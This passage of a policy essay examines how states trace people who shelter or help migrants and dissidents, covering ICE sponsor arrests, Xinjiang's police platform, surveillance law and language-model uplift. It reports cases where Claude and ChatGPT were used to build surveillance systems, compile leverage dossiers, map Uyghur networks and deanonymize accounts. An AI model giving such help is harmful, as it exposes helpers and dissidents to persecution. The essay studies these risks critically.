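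In Chicago, arrests raised people's scores even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted them. An officer who arrested someone partly because of a high score could therefore raise that score further, even if the person had done nothing. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended that any future model treat arrests with and without convictions differently, but it did not measure how often this happened. The police ended the programme in November 2019.

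Evidence from software that predicts places rather than people is mixed. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) describes a field study of PredPol, a program that tells police where to expect crime. Police made more arrests in the areas it picked, but the rate of minority arrests was about the same as when human analysts chose the areas. The researchers thought the extra arrests might reflect better predictions, but a loop like the one in North would also produce them. The researchers acknowledged that their study could not show whether the arrests themselves were biased.

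One raid can also add many edges to an arrest network. If the police had arrested 12 people at the insurance office during the hunt for Dutch-Paris, a network of joint arrests like Chicago's would have gained 66 edges, many between strangers. A customer would have been one hop from a member of the resistance, and anyone the police later arrested with that customer would have been two hops away.

### A persecutor can tolerate false accusations

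A list with 111 innocent people for every helper would still be useful to an investigator. Finding one helper would take 112 visits with the list, compared with 10,000 if the investigator picked people at random. If 20 teams each visited ten people per day, they would need about 50 days to work through the list and nearly 14 years to visit the whole region.

Whether those 50 days seem worthwhile depends on how the searcher weighs the two kinds of mistake. If C is the cost of accusing an innocent person and M is the cost of missing a helper, it makes sense to act when the chance that someone is a helper is above

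C / (C + M)

The threshold is 50 percent when both errors are considered equally bad. Saunders and colleagues mention a study that used it to look for problem police officers, implying that flagging a good officer was as bad as missing a bad one. A court that considers a false accusation ten times worse than a missed offender needs a 91 percent chance that the accused is guilty. A regime that considers missing a helper 200 times worse than raiding an innocent family needs only a 0.5 percent chance that someone is a helper. People on the list have a 0.9 percent chance on average, so the regime would raid them all.

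Saunders and colleagues argue that false positives matter more as the treatment becomes more invasive and harmful. That is true for a police force that is held accountable for the harm it does, but in a persecution, innocent families bear most of C, and the regime may count only its officers' time. The regime may even welcome some false arrests, since people who have seen an innocent neighbour arrested are probably less willing to shelter a stranger.

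Low precision gives helpers some protection. Raids on the wrong homes take up officers' time, and news of them spreads, so a host may have time to move the people she is hiding. But these raids only delay the search, and if her own name is on the list, the police will probably reach her within the 50 days.

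## Where have connections been used against people who help, and what does the law allow?

In most of the documented cases, officials looked up who was helping in existing written records and did not need a program to guess.

News reports often describe record lookups and stated capabilities in the same terms as actual network inference. In a *record lookup*, the connection is already on file, for example on a form that gives a child's new address. Network inference adds a step, such as calculating a score or applying a rule that treats certain contacts as suspicious. A contract or product description is evidence only of a *stated capability*, meaning what an agency wants or a company offers, and not of what anyone has done with it.

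### Sponsors of migrant children

When a child crosses the US border without a parent, the federal Office of Refugee Resettlement looks after the child until a *sponsor*, usually a relative or family friend, can take over. Sponsors have to tell the government who they are and where they live. Some have no legal right to be in the country, so they can be targets of immigration enforcement themselves.

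In 2017 ICE began using this information against parents and sponsors. The Intercept (2019) quotes a plan of 5 May 2017 for a 90- to 120-day operation to arrest people who had helped smuggle children, "including, but not limited to, parents and family members". ICE argued that about 90 percent of unaccompanied children ended up with a relative, and that nothing deterred parents and sponsors from breaking immigration law because nobody had held them accountable.

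One of the people it detained was Wilson, who had lived in the United States for nearly 20 years without legal status. According to Truthout, he sent the government a copy of his Guatemalan passport and bills confirming his address so that his daughter could live with him. Less than nine months after she arrived, ICE agents came to that address. By then the agency had arrested more than 400 people, including sponsors, in what it called a crackdown on people who paid smugglers. A second Intercept article (2019) reports that a small fraction of the arrests led to criminal prosecutions.

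Deportation officers used case-management software from the data company Palantir in this operation. The campaign group Mijente describes an ICE document on how agents at the border could use the software to build cases on children and their families. That use is serious, but keeping linked case files is different from predicting who is a helper. In Wilson's case, ICE looked up an address he had supplied.

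The same thing is now happening on a much larger scale. García, Nguyen and Mahajan (2026), in *ICE arresting relatives trying to take custody of migrant kids*, report that the second Trump administration dropped a rule that barred the refugee office from sharing information about potential sponsors with ICE. They describe Y.R., an undocumented Honduran construction worker near Dallas, who spent almost a year on forms, a background check and a DNA test to get her niece and nephew out of a shelter. In April 2026, two agents arrested her in the car park outside her flat. According to ICE's own documents, the refugee office helped find her.

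*Thousands arrested after child migrant agency tips* (Cooke, 2026) reported, from internal government data, that the office had given ICE more than 460,000 leads since January 2025. A report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, *兒童移民機構洩露資料 逾1.2萬移民與親屬遭逮捕* (2026), puts the resulting arrests at more than 12,000, counting migrants and their relatives. That is roughly one arrest for every 38 leads. This ratio doesn't measure the leads' precision, since several may concern the same person and ICE may not have followed all of them up.

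The government says it is protecting children, and it has some evidence. Richer and Gonzalez (2026), in *Trump administration identifies 'super-sponsors' of migrant children in a possible prosecution tack*, confirm that the previous administration released some children to adults who forced them to work illegally, or who had given plainly false names and addresses. ICE's *Unaccompanied Alien Children Joint Initiative Field Implementation* (2025) is a plan to find children the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had had no contact with since their release. DHS's press release *ICE and State, Local Law Enforcement 287(g) Partners Launch Initiative* (2025) gives examples of sponsors ICE arrested for criminal activity, including a man previously arrested for aggravated assault.

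These are good reasons to check on sponsors, but they don't explain Y.R.'s arrest very well. A judge released her on bond after two weeks, and the children moved in with her the next month. She is still in deportation proceedings. Lawyers for such families say the government is using children as "bait". Children also spent an average of 206 days in federal custody before release in May 2026, up from 37 when Trump took office, partly because of the stricter vetting. Fear of arrest may also lengthen their stay if it keeps relatives from applying, but the two effects can't be separated using these averages.

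Officials searching for "super-sponsors" do more than look up addresses. They count the children linked to each sponsor, which are the sponsor's edges in a network graph, and treat a high count as suspicious. Officials say they have identified more than 15,000 cases in which an adult gained custody of more than one child, and are investigating people who took in more than three unrelated children.

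Taking in several unrelated children is not a crime. A trafficker would have taken in many such children, but so might a woman whom everyone from her home village trusts with their children. Officials announced charges against three people, one of whom they accuse of using false identities to gain custody of children for money. If the charges are true, counting the children each adult takes in can lead investigators to abuse, but three selected cases aren't enough to tell how often it does.

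### Donors, a pastor and aid workers

McKenna never carried out the plan he described to Parliament to ruin the suffragettes' subscribers. Russian prosecutors have gone further against donors to the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded. A Moscow court declared the foundation extremist in June 2021, and after that, giving it money could count as financing extremism, which carries up to eight years in prison. Independent Russian outlets such as Mediazona have since reported many prosecutions over small donations, some of only a few hundred roubles.

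Investigators worked from bank records. This was another record lookup, and an especially easy one, because the payment is both the connection and the alleged crime. The bank statement shows the donor's payment to the foundation, so a prosecutor doesn't need a model to infer it.

US border officials kept a list of people connected to the migrant caravan that travelled through Mexico in late 2018. NBC 7 San Diego published leaked documents in 2019 that named 59 people, including ten journalists and a lawyer. Many of the others were supposed organisers or "instigators". Officials flagged some of the 59 so that officers would stop and question them when they crossed the border.

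The DHS inspector general, in *CBP Targeted Americans Associated with the 2018–2019 Migrant Caravan* (2021), accepted that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had legitimate reasons to flag people suspected of organising or being associated with the caravan. But many officials did not know the agency's rules for flagging people, and they were slow to remove flags they no longer needed. As a result, officers repeatedly stopped some American citizens without good reason.

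A CBP official also asked Mexico to refuse entry to some of the people associated with the caravan. One was Kaji Douša, a pastor from New York who had ministered to migrants in Tijuana. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that the agency had retaliated against her for religious activity that the First Amendment protects. This is a clear case of second-order targeting, because officials acted against her for her association with migrants. However, I know of no algorithm involved, and officials appear to have compiled the list themselves.

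Frontex, the EU's border agency, interviews newly arrived migrants and asks who helped them travel. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data watchdog, announced that it had reprimanded Frontex for routinely passing the details of suspects named in these interviews to the police agency Europol without checking whether Europol strictly needed them. Reporters at Solomon, Le Monde and El País later wrote that aid workers and activists were among the people reported to Europol.

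A tired and frightened person's answer to a border guard is weak evidence of smuggling. But once the answer is in a police database, an officer elsewhere may see only a name and the word "suspect". The reprimand establishes that the agencies shared records improperly, but not that Europol used those records to infer who else was helping.

### Xinjiang's police platform

The strongest evidence of a government acting on inferences from people's connections comes from Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate.

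For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the police app that connects to the platform. Many of the rules it found were simple, such as prompting an officer to find out why somebody is driving a car registered to another person. *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a list the organisation later obtained of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. One woman was on it for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, where Human Rights Watch reached her sister.

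This is the crudest form of network inference. The platform had a record of contact, and a rule made that contact grounds for suspicion without any evidence of what the sisters had talked about. Neither report shows that the platform predicts unrecorded ties or uses anything like a graph neural network. The rule also covers many more people than a search for helpers would, since the sister abroad may not have needed or given any help.

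A leaked police bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in the *China Cables* (2019), reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and criminally detained another 706. About two-thirds of the people flagged therefore lost their freedom. This suggests that human checking cleared far fewer people than it would have if officials had taken false accusations seriously. The bulletin doesn't give the share flagged because of somebody they knew.

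Four calls from a sister are not evidence of terrorism, even if China's policy is meant to prevent it. The Chinese government describes the policy as a response to terrorism and extremism, and there had been deadly attacks in the region before 2017. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated.

### Mapping relationships for deportation officers

ICE now wants to hire analysts to chart people's relationships under a programme called ERO ONE. The programme would serve Enforcement and Removal Operations, the part of ICE that arrests and deports people. Stanley criticised its plans for "network, link, and relationship analysis".

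*ICE plans intel units in every field office to research immigrants* (Wriston and Chapin, 2026) describes a draft statement of work that ICE posted on 18 September 2026. ICE would place three to five contract analysts in each of 24 field offices. They would research individuals using classified and unclassified sources, and draw link charts and network diagrams of people, organisations, places and events.

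Stanley gives the total number of analysts once as 142 and once as 172. The correct total is 142, because Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Is Building a Spy Shop. Here’s the Blueprint*, counts 94 analysts in the field offices, and Wriston and Chapin list 15 at the Washington headquarters and 12, 12 and 9 at three national centres.

Manríquez quotes a passage of the draft that asks for "known, reported, or potential relationships". The word "potential" matters because link prediction guesses at unrecorded relationships. But ICE does not name a method, and an analyst could also simply draw a dotted line between two people who once shared an address.

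According to Manríquez, the draft doesn't limit how many links an analyst may follow from the person ICE wants to arrest, and it has no rule on when a US citizen's name may go on the chart. He imagines charts that include the cousin who co-signed a lease, the parish that runs a food pantry and the co-worker who gives lifts to a building site. These examples are his own, but nothing he quotes would rule them out.

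Under ICE's restrictions, the contractors could not choose whom to arrest, decide whether an operation goes ahead or make the final judgment that somebody is a threat. They would still prepare background research and network analysis before operations. If an officer bases the final decision on a contractor's chart, that decision can only be as reliable as the chart, unless somebody checks the connections it shows.

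So far, ICE has only described what it wants ERO ONE to do. It expects to ask for bids by 10 December 2026 and to spend more than $100 million. Wriston and Chapin say the contract will be awarded in spring 2027, while contracting experts cited in *ICE Planning $100 Million ‘Nightmare’ Domestic Spy Program* (Wimbish, 2026) expected the award around February.

ICE explained its reasons for this kind of work more fully a year earlier, in a draft for a different contract, *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025). It argued that the people it seeks "purposely employ countermeasures" and that searches without social media had had limited success. It wanted contractors at two centres to develop leads around the clock, within 30 minutes for the most urgent cases and eight hours for the least urgent. The urgent cases include terrorism and murder, while the lowest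 priority includes people with no convictions but a significant arrest history.

The draft is unusually explicit about associates. Contractors would first search for data directly connected to the target. The government could then ask them to research the target's relatives, friends and colleagues for clues to the target's location. A friend is researched because the target may be staying in her home. She may face no charge, but officers still come to her home.

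Contractors could use only publicly available sources and approved databases. They could not impersonate anyone online or contact the people whose posts they read. Federal staff would review leads before sending them to field offices. These rules protect against some abuses, such as reading a friend's private messages, but contractors could still use a public photo of a birthday party.

ICE's investigations branch is considering a larger expansion in which it might hire up to 1,500 contract analysts, according to Rahman and Gooding in *ICE Eyes Major Nationwide Expansion With Up to 1,500 Analysts*. Some analysts would use AI to connect large amounts of data and identify leads. People would have to check important AI findings, and government officials would still make the final decisions on targeting. The plan is at the market-research stage, and companies have until 7 January 2027 to respond.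 The branch investigates trafficking and child exploitation, where following networks can do a lot of good, but the administration has moved some of the branch's agents from such cases to deportation work.

Stanley sees ERO ONE as the beginning of a secret police force. He bases much of his case on how the administration behaves elsewhere, particularly a presidential directive that orders agencies to investigate nonprofits, activists and donors to disrupt what it describes as political violence. His worry is reasonable, because the same chart that shows who drives a fugitive to work can show who pays for his lawyer. But ICE's draft refers to national security, public safety and officer safety, and there is no evidence yet that ERO ONE analysts are mapping donors.

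### What Palantir's statement covers

Palantir makes the software behind much of ICE's work. In April 2025 ICE gave it a $30 million contract for a system called Immigration OS, and by September the contract was worth about $60 million. According to 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions*, the work ICE paid for included changes that would allow "complete target analysis of known populations".

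In The Washington Post's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations*, Palantir says that Immigration OS does not track information about undocumented immigrants' relatives who are US citizens. If this is accurate, it is a meaningful limit, since many undocumented people have citizen spouses or children. But it applies to only one product, and it doesn't cover relatives who are not citizens, or friends, landlords and employers of any nationality.

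It is also hard to check, because ICE and Palantir declined to tell The Washington Post how many people the system tracks, which agencies supply its data, or what protects against mistaken identity. Palantir has told Amnesty International that it takes human rights risks seriously but is "not an oversight authority". During Trump's first term, Palantir said it would not work directly with ICE's deportation branch, but it has since dropped that promise. Executives said that public opinion and the agency's structure had changed.

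Other Palantir systems hold records about people who help. Biometric Update's *Palantir, ICE, and the quiet expansion of a biometric dragnet* reports that by 2018 ICE had loaded student visa records, including the names of students' financial sponsors, into an investigative search system. An aunt who pays for a nephew's degree could come up in a search next to criminal intelligence. Biometric Update warns that relatives, classmates and co-workers are at risk. The records support this warning about what the system can do, but the article doesn't document a case in which ICE used the system to target a sponsor.

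### When is sheltering someone a crime?

US federal law makes it a crime to conceal, harbour or shield from detection someone who is in the country illegally, or to attempt to, while knowing or recklessly disregarding that fact. The maximum sentence is usually five years, or ten if the offender acted for financial gain. A narrow exception covers religious organisations that house and support a volunteer minister or missionary.

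Courts disagree about what "harbour" means. In 1976 a federal appeals court in California held that it simply meant giving someone shelter. In *United States v. Costello* (2012), a different appeals court overturned the conviction of a woman who had picked up her boyfriend, an undocumented Mexican man, at a bus station and let him live with her. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that harbouring involves deliberately protecting someone from the authorities, for example by hiding him, and that ordinary cohabitation doesn't qualify.

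A jury can also decide whether help counts as harbouring. Scott Warren, a volunteer with an aid group in the Arizona desert, gave two Central American men food, water and beds in January 2018. Prosecutors charged him with harbouring. The first jury could not agree, and a second acquitted him in November 2019.

A network graph is poor evidence of harbouring because a link between two people doesn't show what the helper knew. Sponsors such as Y.R. are also hard to accuse of hiding a child, since they have told the government where the child will live. But officials can act against a helper without a harbouring conviction. ICE can arrest an undocumented sponsor for her own immigration status, and a citizen may face repeated questioning at the border without seeing a judge.

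The European Union's 2002 directive on facilitation requires EU countries to penalise anyone who intentionally helps a person enter or cross their territory illegally, even for free. It covers helping someone stay illegally only if the helper does it for financial gain. Countries may choose to exempt humanitarian help with entry, so driving the same family across a border can be a crime in one country and lawful in another.

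In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled on the case of Cédric Herrou, a farmer who had helped migrants near the Italian border. It held that the constitutional principle of fraternity protects the freedom to help others for humanitarian reasons, whether or not they are in the country legally. However, it allowed parliament to keep punishing help with illegal entry.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the offence in June 2025, in *Kinsa*. A Congolese woman had flown to Italy with her daughter and niece on false passports. The court ruled that adults who bring in children in their care are not facilitating illegal entry, because they are exercising their responsibility for the children. Under that reasoning, an aunt like Y.R. would have a strong defence if she had brought the children across an EU border herself, but the ruling doesn't protect a stranger who gives them a lift.

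### How far can investigators follow connections?

US law has set an explicit limit on hops, but only for one kind of phone-record search. The NSA originally followed phone records up to three hops from a suspect. President Obama reduced this to two in 2014, and the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote the two-hop limit into law. The government had to get a court's approval for each starting point and show reasonable suspicion of a link to international terrorism.

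Even with a two-hop limit, the records collected in 2018 for 11 targets contained about 19 million different phone numbers or other identifiers, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That is about 1.8 million per target, roughly 70 times the 25,000 people that Mayer and colleagues had estimated for a two-hop search. Identifiers are not the same as people, and hubs such as voicemail numbers may explain much of the difference. The NSA stopped using the programme in 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

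That limit never applied to a deportation officer's link chart. ICE could add a limit to ERO ONE by contract, for instance by requiring a supervisor to approve every hop beyond the first, but Manríquez found no such limit in the draft.

Location records have more protection, at least when the government demands them from a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past locations from phone mast records. The judges reasoned that these records reveal a person's family, political, religious and sexual associations, and that people can hardly avoid creating them.

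The government can also buy location data, which apps collect and brokers sell in bulk. According to heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system*, ICE concluded in an internal legal analysis that it needs no warrant for such data because it is commercially available and comes from public sources or from apps whose users agreed to share it. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the analysis. *Carpenter* concerned records that police obtained by court order, so it did not settle whether its reasoning also applies to purchased data.

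ICE can arrest people and advertisers can't, which weakens its argument that it should be free to buy whatever any company can buy. A woman who let a weather app use her location probably didn't expect the government to learn where she spends every night, and the same dataset may include the phone of a guest in her spare room. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

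European law puts more weight on limiting what companies have to keep. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that EU countries can't make phone companies store everyone's traffic and location data just to fight crime, though they can for a limited time if there is a serious threat to national security. Limiting retention protects a host better than limiting searches does, because nobody can trace a connection through records that no longer exist. But companies may keep some of the same data for billing or advertising.

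### What the EU AI Act bans and what it postpones

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime based *solely* on profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate somebody, so a score based on a woman's calls and travel would probably count. Where sheltering a person is a crime, police could not lawfully use that score alone to predict that she will shelter someone.

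The word "solely" leaves a large gap. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A phone call to a fugitive is a verifiable fact, but whether it is directly linked to a crime depends on what the call was about, which the investigator is trying to find out. If courts accept contact alone as enough, the ban will do little to protect the dentist and the hairdresser.

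Many other police and migration systems are "high-risk" under the Act, including some that profile people during investigations. Their developers and users were due to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until those dates, the police can use such systems without meeting the high-risk requirements, although data protection law still applies.

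The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and a government might well describe a hunt for fugitives that way. It applies only to AI, so it doesn't cover agents who read an address off a sponsor's form or a donor's name off a bank statement.

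## What do language models change?

ICE could find Wilson from the address on his own paperwork. A *language model*, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that reads and writes text, would have added almost nothing. *Uplift* is how much better, faster or cheaper someone does a harmful task with an AI model than with the means they already had. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines uplift similarly and looks at its speed, scale and depth.

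How much a language model helps depends on who is using it. A large state has phone records, registers, analysts and software that draws link charts, so it gains little from a chatbot that can explain network measures such as betweenness. A militia or a small police force may have seized phones and one town's register, but nobody who can write a program. A lone harasser, such as a violent man looking for the friend who took in his wife, mostly has to rely on public information.

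### Programmers and analysts on demand

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) describes an early case. In February 2025, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it attributed to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a program that searched social media for human rights demonstrations and was meant to pass its findings to the Chinese authorities. They also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

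ChatGPT probably helped these users only modestly, because they already had a program and used ChatGPT to fix and sell it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes other accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. Some of their users asked for written proposals for large systems to monitor social media conversations, though OpenAI thought they were acting individually. OpenAI also observed that the people it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods.

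Anthropic's 2026 cases suggest larger effects. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineer for a national surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, texts and voice calls, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. It can also recognise the voice of someone who changes SIM cards and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part that writes dossiers.

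This case is the clearest example of uplift in the companies' reports, because one person did work that would normally take a team of engineers. Anthropic gives no error rates, so the case doesn't show that the platform's guesses are accurate. Research on shared locations suggests that a program looking for secret meetings would often flag people who are only neighbours.

Language models can also replace analysts. In China, a single operator used Claude to write dossiers on religious communities across Asia, including Catholics, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Taiwanese Presbyterians. The subjects ranged from cardinals to private citizens, and each dossier had to list anything that might give the state leverage over the person. According to Anthropic, the unit responsible once had many teams of analysts but has shrunk to a single office, which produces thousands of investigations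 a month. That would save an enormous amount of labor if the dossiers are as useful as the ones the analysts wrote.

Other operations still need many people. In February 2026 OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had tried to get ChatGPT to help undermine Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that investigators then found online activity against dissidents and critics around the world that matched some of the tactics the user had described. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Ben Nimmo describing such operations as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". A language model probably played only a small part in this one.

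AI companies choose which cases to publish, and they see only what happens on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two propaganda campaigns and no surveillance, but this doesn't mean surveillance had stopped. The companies also can't observe how the people in these cases would have managed without AI, so their accounts of how much it helped are informed judgments rather than measurements.

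Writing for Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital surveillance, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) analyse Anthropic's cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. According to a Chinese-language summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), they think AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that governments needed for this work. They also point out that Anthropic's report doesn't prove that any of the spying led to a physical attack.

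### Reading messages for relationships

Metadata has been easier to search than content, but language models weaken this advantage because they can turn ordinary messages into a table too.

Suppose a woman writes to her brother, "Can you take Dad's old coat round to Anna's? He's freezing in that cellar." A phone record shows only that the two siblings were in touch. From the message, a language model could infer that the woman knows her brother, that the brother visits Anna, and that a man is staying in Anna's cellar. It could also label the link between Anna and the man as shelter, which a graph of phone calls can't do. That label might be wrong, because the man could be Anna's husband repairing the boiler.

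Even a model that makes many such mistakes could save a searcher a lot of time. If police hold 100,000 messages, of which 20 mention someone in hiding, an officer who reads 1,000 a day needs 100 days to read them all. A model that flags 90 percent of the 20 and 1 percent of the rest leaves 1,018 messages, or about one day's reading. Its precision is under 2 percent, as bad as the lists that would have sent police to thousands of innocent homes. But a false alarm takes the officer only a few seconds to dismiss, and the innocent family may never know that anyone suspected them. Hosts would therefore lose most of the delay they gain when police raid the wrong homes.

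States are already using language models to extract relationships from text. In an operation that Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, a user tracked Uyghurs in Syria with material from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched people's identities across platforms and mapped their networks. The user wanted to recruit informers who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, and looked for people who had money trouble, were separated from their families or had lost faith in the cause.

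The user also picked out people who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic notes that using those relatives as leverage would require coordination with China's domestic security services. Threatening a cousin in Xinjiang to recruit someone in Syria would be second-order targeting. The Gestapo recruited informers by threatening their families, but it first had to catch a fugitive and identify the family.

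In another case, an Iranian security unit used Claude in a network analysis of 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In the experiment by Radway and colleagues, a model often guessed correctly about the people around a phone's owner, which suggests that such methods can also work on private data.

There is direct evidence that governments use language models to map relationships from text, but none on how often the resulting maps are right. None of Anthropic's cases describes a search for people who were hiding or housing someone. Such a search is a small extrapolation from those cases, because a user who can ask a model to find everyone with relatives in Xinjiang can also ask it to find everyone who has offered to house a stranger.

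### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A helper may post under a pseudonym, for example to ask strangers how to treat a guest who can't go to hospital. Her posts are of limited use to a searcher who doesn't know who she is. *Deanonymization* means identifying the person behind such an account, or finding that two accounts belong to the same person.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can identify the people behind online accounts. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had revealed their real names by linking to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each person to a model that could search the web. It correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent recall) and named the wrong person 25 times (90 percent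 precision). Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was 25 to 52 percent and precision was 72 to 90 percent.

In a second experiment, the researchers worked in the other direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set the program so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it found 45.1 percent of the accounts. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1 percent. This direction may matter more in a hunt for helpers, because a searcher who already knows who the fugitive's sister is could look for accounts where she writes more freely.

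People who had written more about themselves were much easier to match. When Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets of comments about films, the program matched only 8.5 percent of the users at 90 percent precision. It matched 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned just one film in both sets, and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more films in common. A host who posts once under a pseudonym is much safer than one who has used the same account for years.

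The test data probably make this look easier than it is. Someone who links her forum account to her LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, so even with the link removed, she has probably left more clues than a careful person would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for other people, since a program can be set to give no answer when the evidence is weak. This is plausible for people with distinctive careers, but I doubt it holds in a small congregation where many people have the same jobs, schools and worries.

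Their most worrying estimate depends on very rare errors. In most of the tests, everyone had a matching account, which would not be true in a real search. The researchers therefore estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the program could still find 9 percent of those matches at 90 percent precision.

In a million searches, 100 people would have a match and the program would find nine of them. To reach 90 percent precision, it could misidentify only one of the other 999,900 people. But the researchers tested only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure an error rate of one in a million. Even if the program made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be as high as about one in 1,700. At that rate, it would misidentify nearly 600 people while correctly identifying nine, and precision would be under 2 percent.

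Two studies tried to identify people who had been promised some privacy. One used interview transcripts that Anthropic published in December 2025 after removing some identifying details. Anthropic's AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists who had mentioned published work and matched six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. A match doesn't always identify the interviewee, because a paper can have many authors, but some of the six had described a thesis, which has only one author.

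Lermen and colleagues later ran their program on 33 of the scientists' transcripts. It gave 11 names, and they judged nine to be right, which is a precision of 82 percent and a recall of 27 percent. In both studies, the researchers had no answer key and checked the matches by hand against details in the publications. The matches may well be correct, but the precision and recall are uncertain.

Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the transcripts came out and suggested taking them down. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a fair point about consent, but it doesn't help a participant who wrongly believed that removing a few details would keep her anonymous. It also doesn't cover colleagues and other people the participants described, who had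 not agreed to anything.

Neither study tried to find out who was helping whom. Lermen and colleagues left the names of people connected to each user in the descriptions, so the program started with relationships among its clues. If a helper's posts already revealed that she was sheltering someone, deanonymization could identify her. No one has tested finding such posts and then identifying who wrote them, and most people who hide a fugitive probably don't write about it online.

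Language models have mostly changed the cost of identifying anonymous people. Lermen and colleagues say that the models mainly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but at much lower cost. At $1 to $4 per attempt, searching an anonymous forum with 500 active members would cost $500 to $2,000. A police force could always have paid an investigator to do this for one important suspect, but now the police, or a fairly determined private individual, can afford to do it for everyone on the forum.

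### Is access to data the real obstacle?

One objection is that the main limit on a hunt for helpers has always been access to data, not analysis, and much of the evidence supports this. ICE found sponsors by reading their forms, and Russian investigators found Navalny's donors in bank records. The messages about Uyghurs in Syria came from a bulk collection system separate from Claude, and Mali's platform would be useless without the mobile networks. A chatbot may be able to explain to a harasser what to do with his wife's call records, but it can't give him the records. A language model also has no text to analyse if a host and her guest put nothing in writing.

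The objection is weaker where a searcher has the data but can't use it. The person tracking Uyghurs in Syria spoke no Arabic. Claude drafted messages to potential recruits in the local dialect and translated their replies as they came in, which let the user run a recruitment operation that would otherwise have needed an Arabic speaker.

Technical skill can also create access to data. Malian phone companies presumably had call records long before the consultant arrived, but the intelligence service seems to have lacked a system to collect them from all three networks and combine them until Claude helped build one. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) concluded that the barriers to spying on dissidents are falling as AI models improve. The Malian case supports this for governments with legal or physical control over phone networks.

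The objection mostly fails for public text. Anyone can read a forum, but its members had some protection because searching through their posts and comparing them with other sites took time. That protection is much weaker when a language model can do the work for a few dollars per person.

A large state will probably gain most from using language models to read more of the text it already holds, in more languages and with fewer staff. It still has to collect the text, and it already has programs that analyze call records faster and more cheaply than a language model.

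A lone harasser probably gains most from deanonymization. Li got similar results by typing requests into ordinary chat services with web search, without writing code. Hussain and Vincent found that ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, but they didn't compare it with what a user could have learned elsewhere, so the result doesn't measure uplift. None of these studies followed real harassers. A woman who has never posted about her friend's arrival would also leave little for a harasser to find.

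The gain for a militia is the hardest to judge, because the threat reports contain no close example. A militia that has seized phones may hold thousands of private messages and have nobody to read them, and a language model could help read them. The militia would also not need continued access to an AI company's service, because it could run a model on its own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's platform, but the ban did not shut the platform down because its language models run on the agency's own computers.

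## Which requests do AI models refuse?

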